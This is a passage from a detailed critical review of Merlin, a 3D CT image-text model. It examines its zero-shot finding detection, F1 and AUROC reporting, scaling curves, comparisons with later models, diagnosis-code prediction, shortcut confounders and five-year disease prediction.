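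So Merlin's large lead is mostly in ready-made embeddings. That is valuable to a hospital that wants to try many tasks, since training a linear classifier for each one takes very little computing power. A group with thousands of labelled scans and the means to train a whole network gains less from starting with Merlin.

The linear probes may also exaggerate the differences. The 2D models' AUROC is reported as 59.3% below Merlin's, which most plausibly means about 0.51. That is barely better than guessing, even though the team had just trained most of these models on the same diagnosis codes. A more likely explanation is that the probes had too little training. They ran for 10 passes with the small step size used to train Merlin, which is slow for a classifier that starts from random weights. Merlin's own probe also did worse than Merlin does with no labelled examples.

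With better supervised training, however, Dahal and colleagues' classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.85 on the same 30 findings. Even their basic version beat a zero-shot vision-language model that they reran from its public weights. Missing labels may have held back other attempts. *ORGANIC3D* (2026), which trained a newer vision-language model partly on Merlin's data, reports that the label file released with the dataset leaves 74% of positive findings unlabelled.

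### Does 3D or text explain the lead?

The team concludes from these comparisons that models should process the whole scan in 3D and learn from text. Both conclusions are plausible, but they are hard to prove this way because the other models were at a disadvantage.

Some of Merlin's advantage over the 2D and extended models must come from better training conditions. The 2D models trained on single random slices, paired with text about the whole abdomen or a whole organ, so a slice through the bladder could come with a description of the liver. The extended models trained on every slice, but for only 10 passes through the data, against 100 for Merlin. Memory limits meant that the extended ResnetCLIP used batches as small as two, which left as few as one wrong report to compare with each scan.

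Dahal and colleagues tested 2D and 3D encoders under more equal conditions, with the same data preparation and method of combining features. On chest scans, an inflated 3D ResNet had the highest AUROC, 0.857, but DINOv3, a general image model that works from slices, was close behind.

The case for training with text rather than on images alone depends on how well the image-only model is trained. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) introduced VoxelFM, a CT model that learned without reports through self-distillation, in which one copy of a network learns to reproduce another copy's output for a different view of the same image. VoxelFM did well on a range of tasks with its encoder frozen, a setting in which the Merlin team's image-only models had done badly. VoxelFM's developers argue that CT still lacks the large paired datasets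 needed for reliable vision-language models, and that developers should concentrate on good image features for now.

VoxelFM's scores on the Stanford data can't be compared directly with Merlin's, because the two teams evaluated the findings differently. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) explains that the Merlin team tested each finding on equal numbers of positive and negative scans, while VoxelFM's developers used nearly the whole test set and counted any finding the report didn't mention as absent.

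The better method may also vary with the task. Ilse and colleagues trained an image-text model and an image-only model on the same X-rays for the same amount of time. The image-text model improved faster at recognizing findings, but the image-only model was better on tubes and lines, where the exact course of a thin object matters.

### The commercial models

CT Foundation came closest to Merlin among the frozen models. When the team replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, Merlin led by 4.1% in findings F1, and with a tenth of the labels the two models performed about equally. Merlin kept a clearer lead on phenotypes, especially with few labels, but it had an advantage on that test because it had already trained on the same 1,692 phenotypes from the same hospital.

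MedImageInsight was further behind. It is an image-text model trained on about 3.8 million examples from many kinds of medical imaging, including some CT. Because it takes 2D images, the team cut each scan into 160 slices and took the median of their embeddings, which can easily lose a finding visible on only a few slices.

Microsoft has released MedImageInsight's weights, but the team kept them frozen in its tests. Ilse and colleagues found that MedImageInsight did better on some Mayo Clinic tasks after further training on 30,000 of the clinic's own X-rays. The comparison would have been fairer if the team had also trained MedImageInsight on the Stanford scans.

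### What would more data buy?

The team trained Merlin on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the training scans and fitted a curve to the scores. For findings and phenotypes, it obtained these power laws, where D is the number of scans with reports:

F1 = 0.458 × D^0.0524

AUROC = 0.479 × D^0.0568

Under the power law, each doubling of the data multiplies F1 by 2^0.0524, or 1.037, a relative gain of 3.7%. One doubling would raise Merlin's F1 from 0.741 to about 0.77, and the next would require twice as many new scans for the same relative gain. According to the formula, an F1 of 0.90 would take about 400,000 scans, 26 times as many as the team had.

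The AUROC law predicts that each doubling of the data raises AUROC by 4.0%. It can't hold beyond about 425,000 scans, where the formula reaches 1, a perfect score. American hospitals perform that many abdominal CT scans in about a week, so the limit is close. The real curve has to flatten well before that point, and it will probably level off below 1 because some diagnoses don't show on the scan.

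The curves already show signs of flattening. With all 15,331 scans, the formulas predict an F1 of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.83, but Merlin scored 0.741 and 0.812. Ilse and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve to their X-ray results, warn that power laws often hold only over a narrow range, and that more data can make a model worse if it differs from the test data.

Patsatzi and colleagues saw something similar when they added 20,000 abdominal scans from a second hospital, which they call Tri-Valley, to the Merlin training set. A model trained on 15,000 scans drawn at random from the combined set scored 0.673 on the Stanford findings test, against 0.741 for a model trained on about as many Stanford scans. The formula uses only the number of scans, so it would predict the same score for both.

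They then searched the mixed pool for training scans whose images and reports were most similar to those of 5,000 reference scans from Stanford. Trained on just 4,500 of these matches, the model scored 0.742, and training took about 37 hours on one graphics card instead of 140. It also scored slightly higher than the full Stanford model on the Tri-Valley test, with 0.710 against 0.689.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the method also needs the reference set. When Patsatzi and colleagues used a reference set of only 200 scans, the Stanford score reached 0.703 at best, still well above the 0.648 they got from 4,500 scans drawn at random from the same pool. They also selected scans for similarity to Stanford's and then tested on Stanford scans, which makes a high score easier to get. A hospital could use the same method to build a model for its own patients, and a few hundred of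 its own good scans and reports may be enough to guide the selection.

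## Can Merlin recognize findings from a written description?

Merlin can often detect whether a scan shows a finding when given only phrases that describe it. On 30 abdominal findings at Stanford, its average F1 was 0.741, well ahead of the 2D image-text models run on the same test. That score is less impressive given that a program that labeled every finding "present" could get 0.667. Three later groups published AUROCs for Merlin on the public version of the test set, and two of them reported values between 0.77 and 0.83. Newer models reach as high as 0.92.

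### From phrases to an answer

To check a scan for ascites (fluid in the abdominal cavity), a user writes some phrases that describe ascites as present and some that describe it as absent. Merlin turns the scan and each phrase into embeddings, computes the cosine similarity between the scan and each phrase, and averages the similarities within each group. The group with the higher average gives the answer.

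In this example, the similarities are invented, as are all the phrases except "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites", which come from *Merlin*.

| Phrase | Group | Similarity to the scan |
|---|---|---|
| large volume ascites present | Present | 0.22 |
| small amount of ascites | Present | 0.34 |
| ascites around the liver | Present | 0.31 |
| no ascites | Absent | 0.24 |
| no free fluid in the abdomen | Absent | 0.20 |

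The "present" phrases average 0.29 and the "absent" phrases 0.22, so the answer is "present". This patient has only a little fluid, so the phrase about a large volume fits poorly and lowers the "present" average. The team wrote phrases for different subtypes, locations and severities of each finding so that some would fit any given case.

A zero-shot finding needs no labelled scans, but the model's training data may already describe it. Radiologists often write about ascites, for example, and Merlin trained on 15,331 of their reports.

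The method works only if the text encoder separates a finding from its negation, and text encoders are often bad at this. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (Durugöl, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a large general-purpose text encoder. Across 43 findings, the typical similarity between a finding and its negation was 0.84, compared with 0.55 between two different findings. The encoder therefore placed "no ascites" much closer to "ascites" than to other conditions. Training a smaller encoder on sentences from chest CT reports did not solve the problem. Merlin's text encoder is a different model and was trained together with the image encoder, so it may do better, but the same weakness could somewhat reduce its accuracy.

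### How the team built the test

To find test cases, the team searched the Stanford reports for the same phrases. It counted a scan as positive if its report contained a "present" phrase and as negative if it contained an "absent" phrase, then checked the matches by hand. It used equal numbers of positive and negative scans for each finding, so that guessing would earn the same score on rare findings as on common ones.

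The labels therefore record what the radiologist wrote, and a scan whose report never mentions ascites is not in the ascites test. The search also misses findings that a report describes in different words, such as "enlarged liver" for hepatomegaly.

Using one set of phrases for both purposes probably helped Merlin. The team says that a user's prompts are "likely distinct from prompts seen during training". But the prompts in this test match the wording of Stanford reports. Stanford's radiologists use a standard template for negative findings, so Merlin had probably seen "no ascites", or something very close to it, many times. A user who words prompts differently may get worse results.

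### The scores

Merlin's average F1 on the 30 findings was 0.741 (95% confidence interval 0.727 to 0.755). The table gives the averages for the 2D models.

| Model | As released | Fine-tuned on single slices | Extended to 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.276 | 0.272 | 0.632 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.285 | 0.432 | 0.587 |
| ResnetCLIP | – | 0.293 | 0.614 |

The first two columns come from comparing every slice with every phrase and averaging the results, which dilutes findings that appear on only a few slices. When the team used only the best-matching slice, the F1 of the released models rose by about 30%, to roughly 0.36 for OpenCLIP and 0.38 for BiomedCLIP. After fine-tuning, averaging worked better. The team suggests this is because it fine-tuned the models on random slices, which discouraged them from relying on any particular one.

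The fairest comparison is with the models extended to 3D, the best of which scored 0.109 lower than Merlin. A version of Merlin without report splitting scored 0.656, only slightly higher than that model, so much of Merlin's lead seems to depend on how the team prepared the text.

### What does an F1 of 0.741 mean here?

The team does not state which kind of F1 it used. The usual F1 for a yes-or-no question measures only how well a model identifies "present" findings. Another common version averages the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent". The two can differ greatly, as this table shows for 100 scans with ascites and 100 without.

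| Model's behavior | Cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 for "present" | Average of both F1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "present" | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always answers "absent" | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rarely raises an alarm | 49 | 5 | 72% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Makes both errors equally often | 74 | 26 | 74% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
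| Catches everything | 100 | 70 | 65% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Never raises a false alarm | 59 | 0 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The released models' low scores suggest that the team used the F1 for "present". If it had averaged both F1s, a model that always gave the same answer would get 0.33, and OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP would have to be wrong more often than right on many findings to score below 0.29. The scores are simpler to explain with the F1 for "present", because a model with no skill might answer "present" for every scan on 13 of the findings and "absent" for every scan on the other 17. Its average F1 would be 13 × 0.667 / 30, or 0.29, almost exactly what the released models got.

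On this reading, every 2D model in the previous table, including the three extended to 3D, scored lower than always answering "present" would. Merlin without report splitting also scored lower, while full Merlin scored 0.074 higher.

The extended models could still be useful. The model in the table that rarely answers "present" gets 72% of the scans right, even though its F1 is lower than that of a program that ignores the scan. Answering "present" more often tends to raise F1 for "present", and the effect is large on a balanced test. Some of the gap between Merlin and the extended models could therefore come from how readily each answers "present". The team could have settled this by reporting precision and recall, or AUROC.

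The last three rows of the table also show that we can infer little about a single finding from an F1 of 0.74. Accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 80%, and the mistakes could be mostly false alarms or mostly missed cases, a difference that matters greatly for a finding like appendicitis.

In a hospital, most findings are far less common than in this test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and a model is right 74% of the time both for patients who have it and for those who don't. It catches 37 cases and raises 247 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms are right and its F1 falls to 0.22. *ORGANIC-3D* (Liu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Its own model, tested on the Merlin test scans without balancing them, averaged 80% accuracy across positive and negative cases, but its F1 was only 0.41.

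### Easy and hard findings

Merlin does best on large or conspicuous findings. The team's examples are fluid around the lungs, an enlarged spleen, ascites, a surgically removed gallbladder, an enlarged prostate, swelling throughout the body and an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta. The team says Merlin's scores on these findings stayed high even at other hospitals.

Appendicitis, metastatic cancer, enlarged lymph nodes and free air are harder to recognize. These can be small, and free air can appear in many places. Merlin represents the whole abdomen in one embedding of 512 numbers, so a few bubbles of gas are easily lost. The hard findings include some of the most urgent, since free air can mean a perforated bowel.

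In the VerSe dataset, where experts had graded spinal fractures, Merlin detected fractures with an F1 of 0.767, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.87. If half of the scans had fractures, answering "present" for every scan would again score 0.667, which is inside that interval.

The team also cropped the VerSe scans in a way that probably made the test easier. For patients with a fracture, it used the experts' annotations to choose a part of the scan likely to contain the fracture. For the others, it used the center of the scan. A hospital would not know in advance where to crop. The two kinds of crop may also show different parts of the spine, which could reveal which patients had a fracture.

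### Why did training with labels do worse?

The linear probe, trained on Merlin's frozen features with labels for the same 30 findings, had an F1 of 0.577 with a tenth of the training data and 0.641 with all of it. Merlin therefore did better with phrases alone than with thousands of labelled scans. The team credits the link between images and text that Merlin learned in pretraining, and notes that zero-shot classification also beat supervised baselines in the work on CLIP.

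That can't be the whole explanation, because comparing a scan with phrases is itself a kind of linear classification. If v is the scan's embedding, p is the average embedding of the "present" phrases and n is the average for the "absent" phrases, with every phrase and scan embedding scaled to length 1, then:

average similarity to "present" − average similarity to "absent" = v · (p − n)

The answer is "present" when this number is above zero. A linear probe also multiplies the embedding by a set of weights and checks the sign of the result. A probe using the same embedding could learn p − n as its weights and match the zero-shot result exactly, so with enough labels and training it should do at least about as well.

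So the probe's lower score more likely reflects how the team trained or tested it. The training was probably too short, as with the team's other linear probes. The labels may also have biased the probe towards "absent". If most of the labels for a finding are negative, a probe predicts "present" only when the evidence is strong, so it misses many cases on a balanced test. Comparing phrases avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common each finding is among the labels.

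The two scores may come from different tests. The probe's confidence interval is 0.574 to 0.701, more than four times as wide as zero-shot Merlin's, though two models tested on the same scans would normally have intervals of similar width. The team describes balancing positive and negative scans only for the zero-shot test. If it tested the probe on scans with the natural share of positives, the probe's F1 would be lower for that reason alone.

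### Later results on the public test set

Most later work on these 30 findings uses AUROC, which avoids some of the problems with F1. It requires no cutoff between "present" and "absent", and removing negative scans at random does not change the expected score. But AUROC still depends on which scans count as negative and on how the phrases are worded.

Kenia, McNamara and Lotter (2026) kept Merlin frozen and added a small network on top in *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*. They used TotalSegmentator, an outlining tool, to divide each scan into 44 anatomical structures, and averaged Merlin's features within each one. They then used a transformer to combine information across the structures, and matched each structure to the corresponding part of the report. Their test kept all the negative scans instead of balancing them with the positive ones.

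Durugöl and colleagues built a model called STAT. A language model first split each report into individual findings and marked each one as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers then trained a small layer to match those findings to small patches of the scan, leaving the image and text encoders unchanged. They used the test labels released with the Merlin dataset and, for each finding, skipped scans whose reports did not mention it.

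Liu and colleagues trained a new model, ORGANIC-3D, on public chest and abdominal scans. Because the released labels miss most positive findings, they had one language model relabel the test reports and a second confirm the results. They reported scores on both sets of labels.

| Test | Merlin | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Kenia and colleagues, all negatives kept | 0.773 | 0.821, or 0.837 with extra weight on the relevant organs |
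| Durugöl and colleagues, released labels | 0.825 | 0.923 |
| Durugöl and colleagues, eight fixed pairs of phrases per finding | 0.777 | 0.892 |
| Liu and colleagues, released labels | 0.643 | 0.901 |
| Liu and colleagues, new labels | 0.603 | 0.877 |

Merlin's AUROC ranges from 0.60 to 0.83 in these tests, even though the model is the same and the scans are nearly the same. Comparing a new model's score with a Merlin score from another paper therefore tells us little. Comparisons within each row are more reliable, but even there, Durugöl and colleagues took the 0.825 for Merlin from the developers of FlexiCT, another CT model, instead of measuring it themselves.

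Part of the spread comes from how studies treat findings that a report doesn't mention. When Durugöl and colleagues counted these findings as absent instead of skipping those scans, STAT fell from 0.923 to 0.889. An explicit statement that a finding is absent is more reliable than no mention of it, because the radiologist may have missed the finding or described it in unusual words. Liu and colleagues' new labels also made the test harder, with nearly all the models they tested scoring lower than on the released labels.

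Wording matters about as much. In Liu and colleagues' test, the score of a rival model called Jolia rose from 0.762 to 0.817 on the released labels with longer prompts. But STAT's score fell from 0.923 with just the name of each finding, the form it had trained on, to 0.892 with the eight pairs of phrases that Jolia's developers had written.

Neither factor easily explains why Merlin's AUROC was only 0.643 in Liu and colleagues' test on the released labels. They say they used each model's published prompts and preprocessing, but the score is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.741 that Merlin's team reported. If the scores of positive and negative scans follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.825 allows about 75% accuracy on a balanced test, which fits that F1 well, while 0.643 allows only about 60%. A difference in how Liu and colleagues ran Merlin seems more likely than a real weakness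 of that size, so the other two groups' figures are probably better estimates.

### Why are the newer models better?

Kenia and colleagues' result shows that Merlin's features contain more information than its single embedding preserves. They trained their network in less than an hour once the features were ready, without changing Merlin. The largest gains were often on subtle findings in one organ, such as kidney cysts, calcium in the aortic valve and an enlarged liver. The gain was smaller for free air, which belongs to no particular organ. Training Merlin further along with the new network raised the average by only 0.008.

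However, dividing the scan by organ is not enough. A simpler version that handled each organ separately reached 0.798, against 0.821 for the full network. Kenia and colleagues show two patients whose spleens look about the same size, though only one is labeled as having an enlarged spleen. Their full network identified the right patient, while the versions that looked at each organ alone missed the case. The surrounding organs matter because a spleen that is normal in a large person may be enlarged in a small one.

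STAT's much larger lead comes partly from differences in training. The language model that prepared STAT's training data extracted thousands of findings, including the 30 in the test, so STAT had in effect trained on labels for them. Merlin was trained on report text and diagnosis codes, without extracted labels for the test findings. When Durugöl and colleagues removed every test finding from the training text for chest scans and retrained STAT, its AUROC dropped by nearly ten points. They did not repeat this on the abdominal scans. STAT's image encoder was also pretrained on the Merlin test scans, though without their reports.

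Still, making better use of the reports helps. In Durugöl and colleagues' experiments on chest scans, training on single sentences instead of whole reports added about 20 points of AUROC, and extracting individual findings added about four more. More than half of that four-point gain came from recording whether each finding was present or absent. Merlin's training also split reports into smaller parts, by organ, but a section on one organ can still mix several findings, some present and some absent.

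Two other models are harder to compare. NV-Reason-CT is a generative model that answers questions about a scan in words. Durugöl and colleagues list its AUROC as 0.833 and note that its developers had not trained it on Merlin's data but had tuned its prompt on the test set, which tends to inflate a score. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.741 for it on their new labels. VoxelFM, the CT model trained without reports, can't work from a written description. According to *NV-Reason-CT*, VoxelFM's developers trained a classifier with labels for all 30 findings, so its results belong with those of supervised models.

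Such classifiers no longer have a clear advantage on this test. Durugöl and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.874 for GreenRFM, which has a fixed output for each finding and was trained on labels extracted from reports. Another classifier, CT-IDP, uses organ measurements and scored 0.897, but on only 22 of the findings. STAT scored 0.947 on the same 22.

### Does the answer depend on the right organ?

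A model can identify a finding correctly by relying on abnormalities that often accompany it, such as other signs of liver disease in patients with ascites. Liu and colleagues tested for this by erasing organs from the scans, filling them with the density of fat or soft tissue. They measured how much further AUROC fell when they erased the organ that contained the finding than when they erased an unrelated organ.

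Merlin's AUROC on the abdominal scans fell by only 1.8 points more when the relevant organ was erased, compared with 21.3 points for ORGANIC-3D, which had trained on scans with erased organs. This suggests that Merlin often relies on evidence elsewhere in the body, but its AUROC started at a suspiciously low 0.603, only about ten points above chance, so it had little room to fall.

They also gave each model a correct sentence about a finding on one side of the body and the same sentence with left and right swapped. On abdominal scans, which included findings in the kidneys and bones, Merlin picked the correct sentence 53.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). ORGANIC-3D scored 63.8%, the highest of any model they tested. Users therefore can't rely on Merlin to distinguish a stone in the left kidney from one in the right.

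## Can it predict diagnoses, present and future, from a scan?

Across 692 groups of diagnosis codes, Merlin gives a patient who has a diagnosis a higher score than one who doesn't about 81% of the time. For six chronic diseases that doctors recorded up to five years after the scan, the figure is about 76%. On both averages, Merlin beat the networks the team trained for comparison, sometimes narrowly. But most of the diagnoses are rare, so a hospital that acted on the scores would get far more false alarms than correct ones. Some of the scores probably reflect how old or ill a patient is rather than signs of the disease itself.

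### From codes to phenotypes

The 1,692 phenotypes are based on 16,553 distinct diagnosis codes. These codes overlap partly because American hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth in October 2015, midway through the period the scans cover. *Merlin* reports 5,686 codes from the ninth edition and 10,867 from the tenth. The published averages leave out 1,000 phenotypes that had too few positive test scans. These were the rarest conditions, for which Merlin also had the fewest training examples.

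The remaining phenotypes have an average prevalence of 3.1%, so a test scan is positive for about 21 of them on average. That number is high for one hospital visit, partly because of how sick the patients were and partly because the team also marked every broader condition above each specific one.

The team also sorted the phenotypes into families. The most common family was abdominal pain, recorded for 68% of the test scans, followed by noninfective disorders of the digestive tract at 51%. Abdominal pain is usually the reason for ordering the scan and can't be seen on it. Merlin did well on diseases of the liver, kidneys, ureters and digestive tract, where a visible cause is more likely.

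### Good ranking, many false alarms

Merlin's average AUROC was 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.808 to 0.816) and its average AUPRC was 0.142. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.031, so Merlin's was 4.6 times the chance level, but most of its positive predictions would still be wrong.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 31 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A model's scores for patients with and without the condition follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.812. The hospital chooses the minimum score that triggers an alarm.

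| Alarm setting | Cases caught, out of 31 | False alarms, out of 969 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 23 | 257 | 8% |
| Strict | 11 | 48 | 19% |
| Very strict | 4 | 10 | 29% |

At the sensitive setting, the model is right about 73% of patients with the condition and 73% of those without it. But there are 31 times as many patients without it, so false alarms far outnumber the cases the model catches. For most alarms to be right, the hospital would have to set the threshold so high that the model caught only about one of the 31 patients with the condition. This imaginary model's AUPRC is about 0.18, a little better than Merlin's average.

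Merlin's results on common and rare phenotypes show the same effect in real data. Its AUROC was 0.804 on the most common quarter of the phenotypes and 0.808 on the rarest quarter, so it ranks patients about equally well for both. But its AUPRC was 0.290 on the common ones and 0.050 on the rare ones.

NIH explained the 81% correctly in its press release, but it later summarized the figure as "81% accuracy". An accuracy of 81% would be poor here, because a program that answered "no" for every patient and every phenotype would be about 97% accurate.

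*Merlin* proposes that the model could identify the appropriate diagnosis codes for a scan and so reduce billing errors. But the model predicts 1,692 phenotypes, each of which can cover many codes, so someone would still have to choose the exact code. With an AUPRC of 0.142, that person would also have to reject many false alarms. Using the scores to check for codes that a hospital may have forgotten seems more realistic, at least for the phenotypes the model predicts best.

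The number of phenotypes Merlin predicts with an AUROC above 0.9 is uncertain. The paper's text gives 102, which NIH repeated, but its detailed results table gives 93 for Merlin and 103 for the version trained without splitting reports. An older count or a mix-up between the two versions could explain the difference. However, a simple mix-up would not produce the near match between the text and the table for phenotypes above 0.85 (258 and 259).

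Chance also affects how many phenotypes score above 0.9. If a phenotype has 21 positive test scans and Merlin's true AUROC for it is 0.85, a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC implies that Merlin would score above 0.9 on it about one time in six. Chance also moves some phenotypes from above 0.9 to below it, but far more phenotypes lie below 0.9 than above it, so chance probably raises the total.

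### The networks Merlin beat

The press release reported that Merlin outperformed "several variants of two other models" at predicting codes. These must be ConvNeXt and Swin, two general designs for image networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, like Merlin's image encoder, but with larger filters. Swin is a transformer that compares patches of an image within small windows. The Merlin team trained both on the same codes as Merlin.

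| Network | Training labels | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Codes | 0.736 | 0.088 |
| ConvNeXt, small | Codes | 0.761 | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | Codes | 0.768 | 0.106 |
| ConvNeXt, base | Codes | 0.773 | 0.110 |
| ConvNeXt, base, with thinner filters | Codes | 0.789 | 0.131 |
| ResNet50 | Codes | 0.798 | 0.137 |
| ResNet152 (Merlin's image encoder) | Codes | 0.801 | 0.140 |
| Merlin | Codes and reports | 0.812 | 0.142 |
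| Merlin without report splitting | Codes and reports | 0.814 | 0.153 |

The Swin network had only 3 million parameters because larger transformers need too much memory for whole scans, so its last place is weak evidence against transformers in general. ConvNeXt's AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.789 when its inflated filters covered three positions along the slice axis instead of seven. The team concludes that smaller filters suit CT better, and a finer first layer also helped the ResNet slightly.

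The team also concludes that performance "consistently improves" with network size. The table doesn't quite support that, since the tiny ConvNeXt beat the small one, and ResNet152, with three times as many layers as ResNet50, scored only 0.003 higher.

Merlin's own encoder, trained on codes alone, came closest to the full model, at 0.801. Most of Merlin's lead over ConvNeXt and Swin therefore comes from the choice of network, and the radiology reports add about 0.011. The reports add only 0.002 to AUPRC, and for the rarest quarter of phenotypes they lowered it slightly, from 0.054 to 0.050. Training on whole reports worked better on this task, with an AUPRC of 0.153. Splitting the reports greatly improved the recognition of findings but seems to have reduced Merlin's performance here.

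Training on more scans would probably improve AUPRC more than AUROC. The team's scaling curve for AUPRC is much steeper and implies a relative gain of 18% each time the training data doubles, though from a very low base.

### What does a diagnosis code measure?

Some diagnosis codes record what the scan showed. If a radiologist reports gallstones, the doctor may enter that code before the patient goes home, and Merlin's task is then to reproduce the radiologist's finding. Other codes come from blood tests, a conversation with the patient or an older record.

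Codes can also be wrong. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the Merlin group, lists missing codes, mistaken codes, late entries and differences in coding habits between institutions. Such errors can make a model look worse than it is. If Merlin detects gallstones that nobody coded, the finding counts as a false alarm, so the AUPRC may understate the true share of correct alarms.

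Conversely, a model can score well on a condition it can't detect. High blood pressure doesn't show on a CT scan, but people who have it tend to be older and have more calcium in their arteries, and those things do show. A model can use them to rank patients better than chance. That may be useful to a researcher who has only scans, but it is less useful to a doctor, who already knows the patient's age and can measure blood pressure with a cuff.

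Very ill patients pose a related difficulty. They stay in the hospital longer and receive more diagnosis codes, so a drain or breathing tube on the scan is a clue to dozens of phenotypes.

### Checks for shortcuts

The Merlin team tested for such shortcuts by altering scans, a method called counterfactual analysis. A second network compressed each scan into a short code and rebuilt the scan from it. The team nudged the code in the direction that lowered Merlin's score for a phenotype, rebuilt the scan and looked at what had changed. If the score depends on the disease, the disease should shrink in the new image.

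In both published examples, the scan changed to match the lower score. When the team lowered the score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the fluid beside the patient's left lung receded, and when they lowered the score for an enlarged spleen, the spleen got smaller.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the easiest cases. The team chose the two conditions because their signs are well understood and easy to see on a single slice, and showed one patient for each. The check didn't cover the doubtful phenotypes, which are those with no obvious sign, such as high blood pressure.

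A broader audit of a similar model found many suspicious patterns. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ACT on chest scans and the Merlin dataset. They extracted 376,194 short observations from the radiology reports, such as a description of a dilated bile duct. For a separate set of chest scans, taken to look for clots in the lungs, they grouped the patients' codes into the same 1,692 phenotypes as the Merlin team. They trained linear probes for the 221 phenotypes with at least 50 positive test scans, then ranked the observations by how closely each matched the direction of a probe's weights.

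Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 lists. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and the coronary arteries ranked first for 20 phenotypes, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Descriptions of lung disease ranked first for high blood sodium, which isn't visible on CT. Surgical drains and stents ranked first for some cancers that had spread. Other lists made clinical sense. For pneumonia, for example, the top observations all described clouded lung tissue.

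Wu and colleagues suggest that the calcium phrase is a proxy for age and poor heart health, and that the drains and stents are proxies for earlier treatment. For 86 phenotypes, they restricted the probes to observations a clinician would accept as relevant. The average AUROC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it, so the irrelevant observations were not necessary for accuracy.

The audit covered ACT, not Merlin, and it describes each probe as a whole. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that a shortcut decided any particular patient's score. But Merlin learned from the same kind of codes, grouped the same way, so it probably has the same problem. A stricter test would compare patients of similar age who received similar care. Wu and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detector for X-rays whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when researchers matched patients this way.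 The Merlin team did not run a matched test.

### Who counts as healthy?

For five-year prediction, the team looked for codes entered after the scan and sorted patients into four classes, separately for each of the six diseases. In this example, the disease is diabetes, and the invented patients all had a scan in June 2015.

| Patient's record | Class | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes code, last visit in 2021 | Healthy | Negative example |
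| First diabetes code in 2022 | Healthy | Negative example |
| First diabetes code in 2018 | Progressor | Positive example |
| Diabetes code from 2012 | Already progressed | Left out |
| No diabetes code, last visit in 2017 | Censored | Left out |

"Healthy" only means free of the disease in question for five years, so a patient with liver cancer can be a healthy example for diabetes. The NIH release misleadingly describes the test as predicting disease in "healthy patients".

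Censoring is reasonable because a patient who moved away after two years may have developed diabetes elsewhere, and labelling that person healthy would be a guess. But leaving censored patients out also changes the makeup of the groups. A patient who died after two years without diabetes is excluded, while one who got a diabetes code after one year and then died still counts as a progressor. The healthy group therefore includes only people who survived and kept returning to Stanford.

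The five years start on the day of the scan. If a doctor first enters a code for osteoporosis a week later, perhaps because of the scan, the patient counts as a successful "prediction". Some of the positive cases may therefore have already had the disease when they were scanned. Holland and colleagues reduced this risk in their own study by counting only diagnoses made between one and four years after the scan, but they still warn that some apparent predictions may reflect existing disease that nobody had recorded.

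### Fine-tuning on a few hundred patients

The team fine-tuned Merlin on scans it had not already used to train the model or choose between versions. During fine-tuning, it did not use patients who already had diabetes to train the diabetes prediction, but it could still use them to train predictions for the other five diseases.

After the sorting, only 515 to 640 training scans had a usable label for any one disease, and between 68 and 136 of those were positive. The team used 60% of the available scans for training, which would be about 3,080 scans if they came from the 5,137 in the Stanford test set, as the description implies.

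The table compares four starting points for the same ResNet152 network, each fine-tuned on all the available labels.

| Disease | Progressors / healthy in training | Random weights | Photographs | Photographs, then codes | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 / 513 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 80 / 474 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Hypertension | 111 / 404 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
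| Ischemic heart disease | 69 / 518 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 136 / 504 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Osteoporosis | 68 / 527 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Average AUROC | | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Merlin's average of 0.757 is about 0.05 higher than that of the team's main baseline, the network first trained on photographs. The lead is largest for ischemic heart disease, at 0.08. For osteoporosis, Merlin scored 0.80 and the baseline 0.74.

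For diabetes, Merlin scored 0.72, while the network pretrained on photographs and a network that started from random weights both scored 0.74. These differences are well within the margin of error, so pretraining probably neither helped nor hurt. This may be because the main visible sign of diabetes risk is body fat, which is so easy to see on a scan that any network can learn to measure it from a few hundred examples.

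Most of the improvement from the reports also came from osteoporosis. Merlin scored 0.12 higher than the network pretrained on codes for osteoporosis, and no more than 0.02 higher for any other disease. Radiologists may mention thin or fractured bones in a report even when nobody enters a code for osteoporosis, which would explain why the reports helped so much with that disease.

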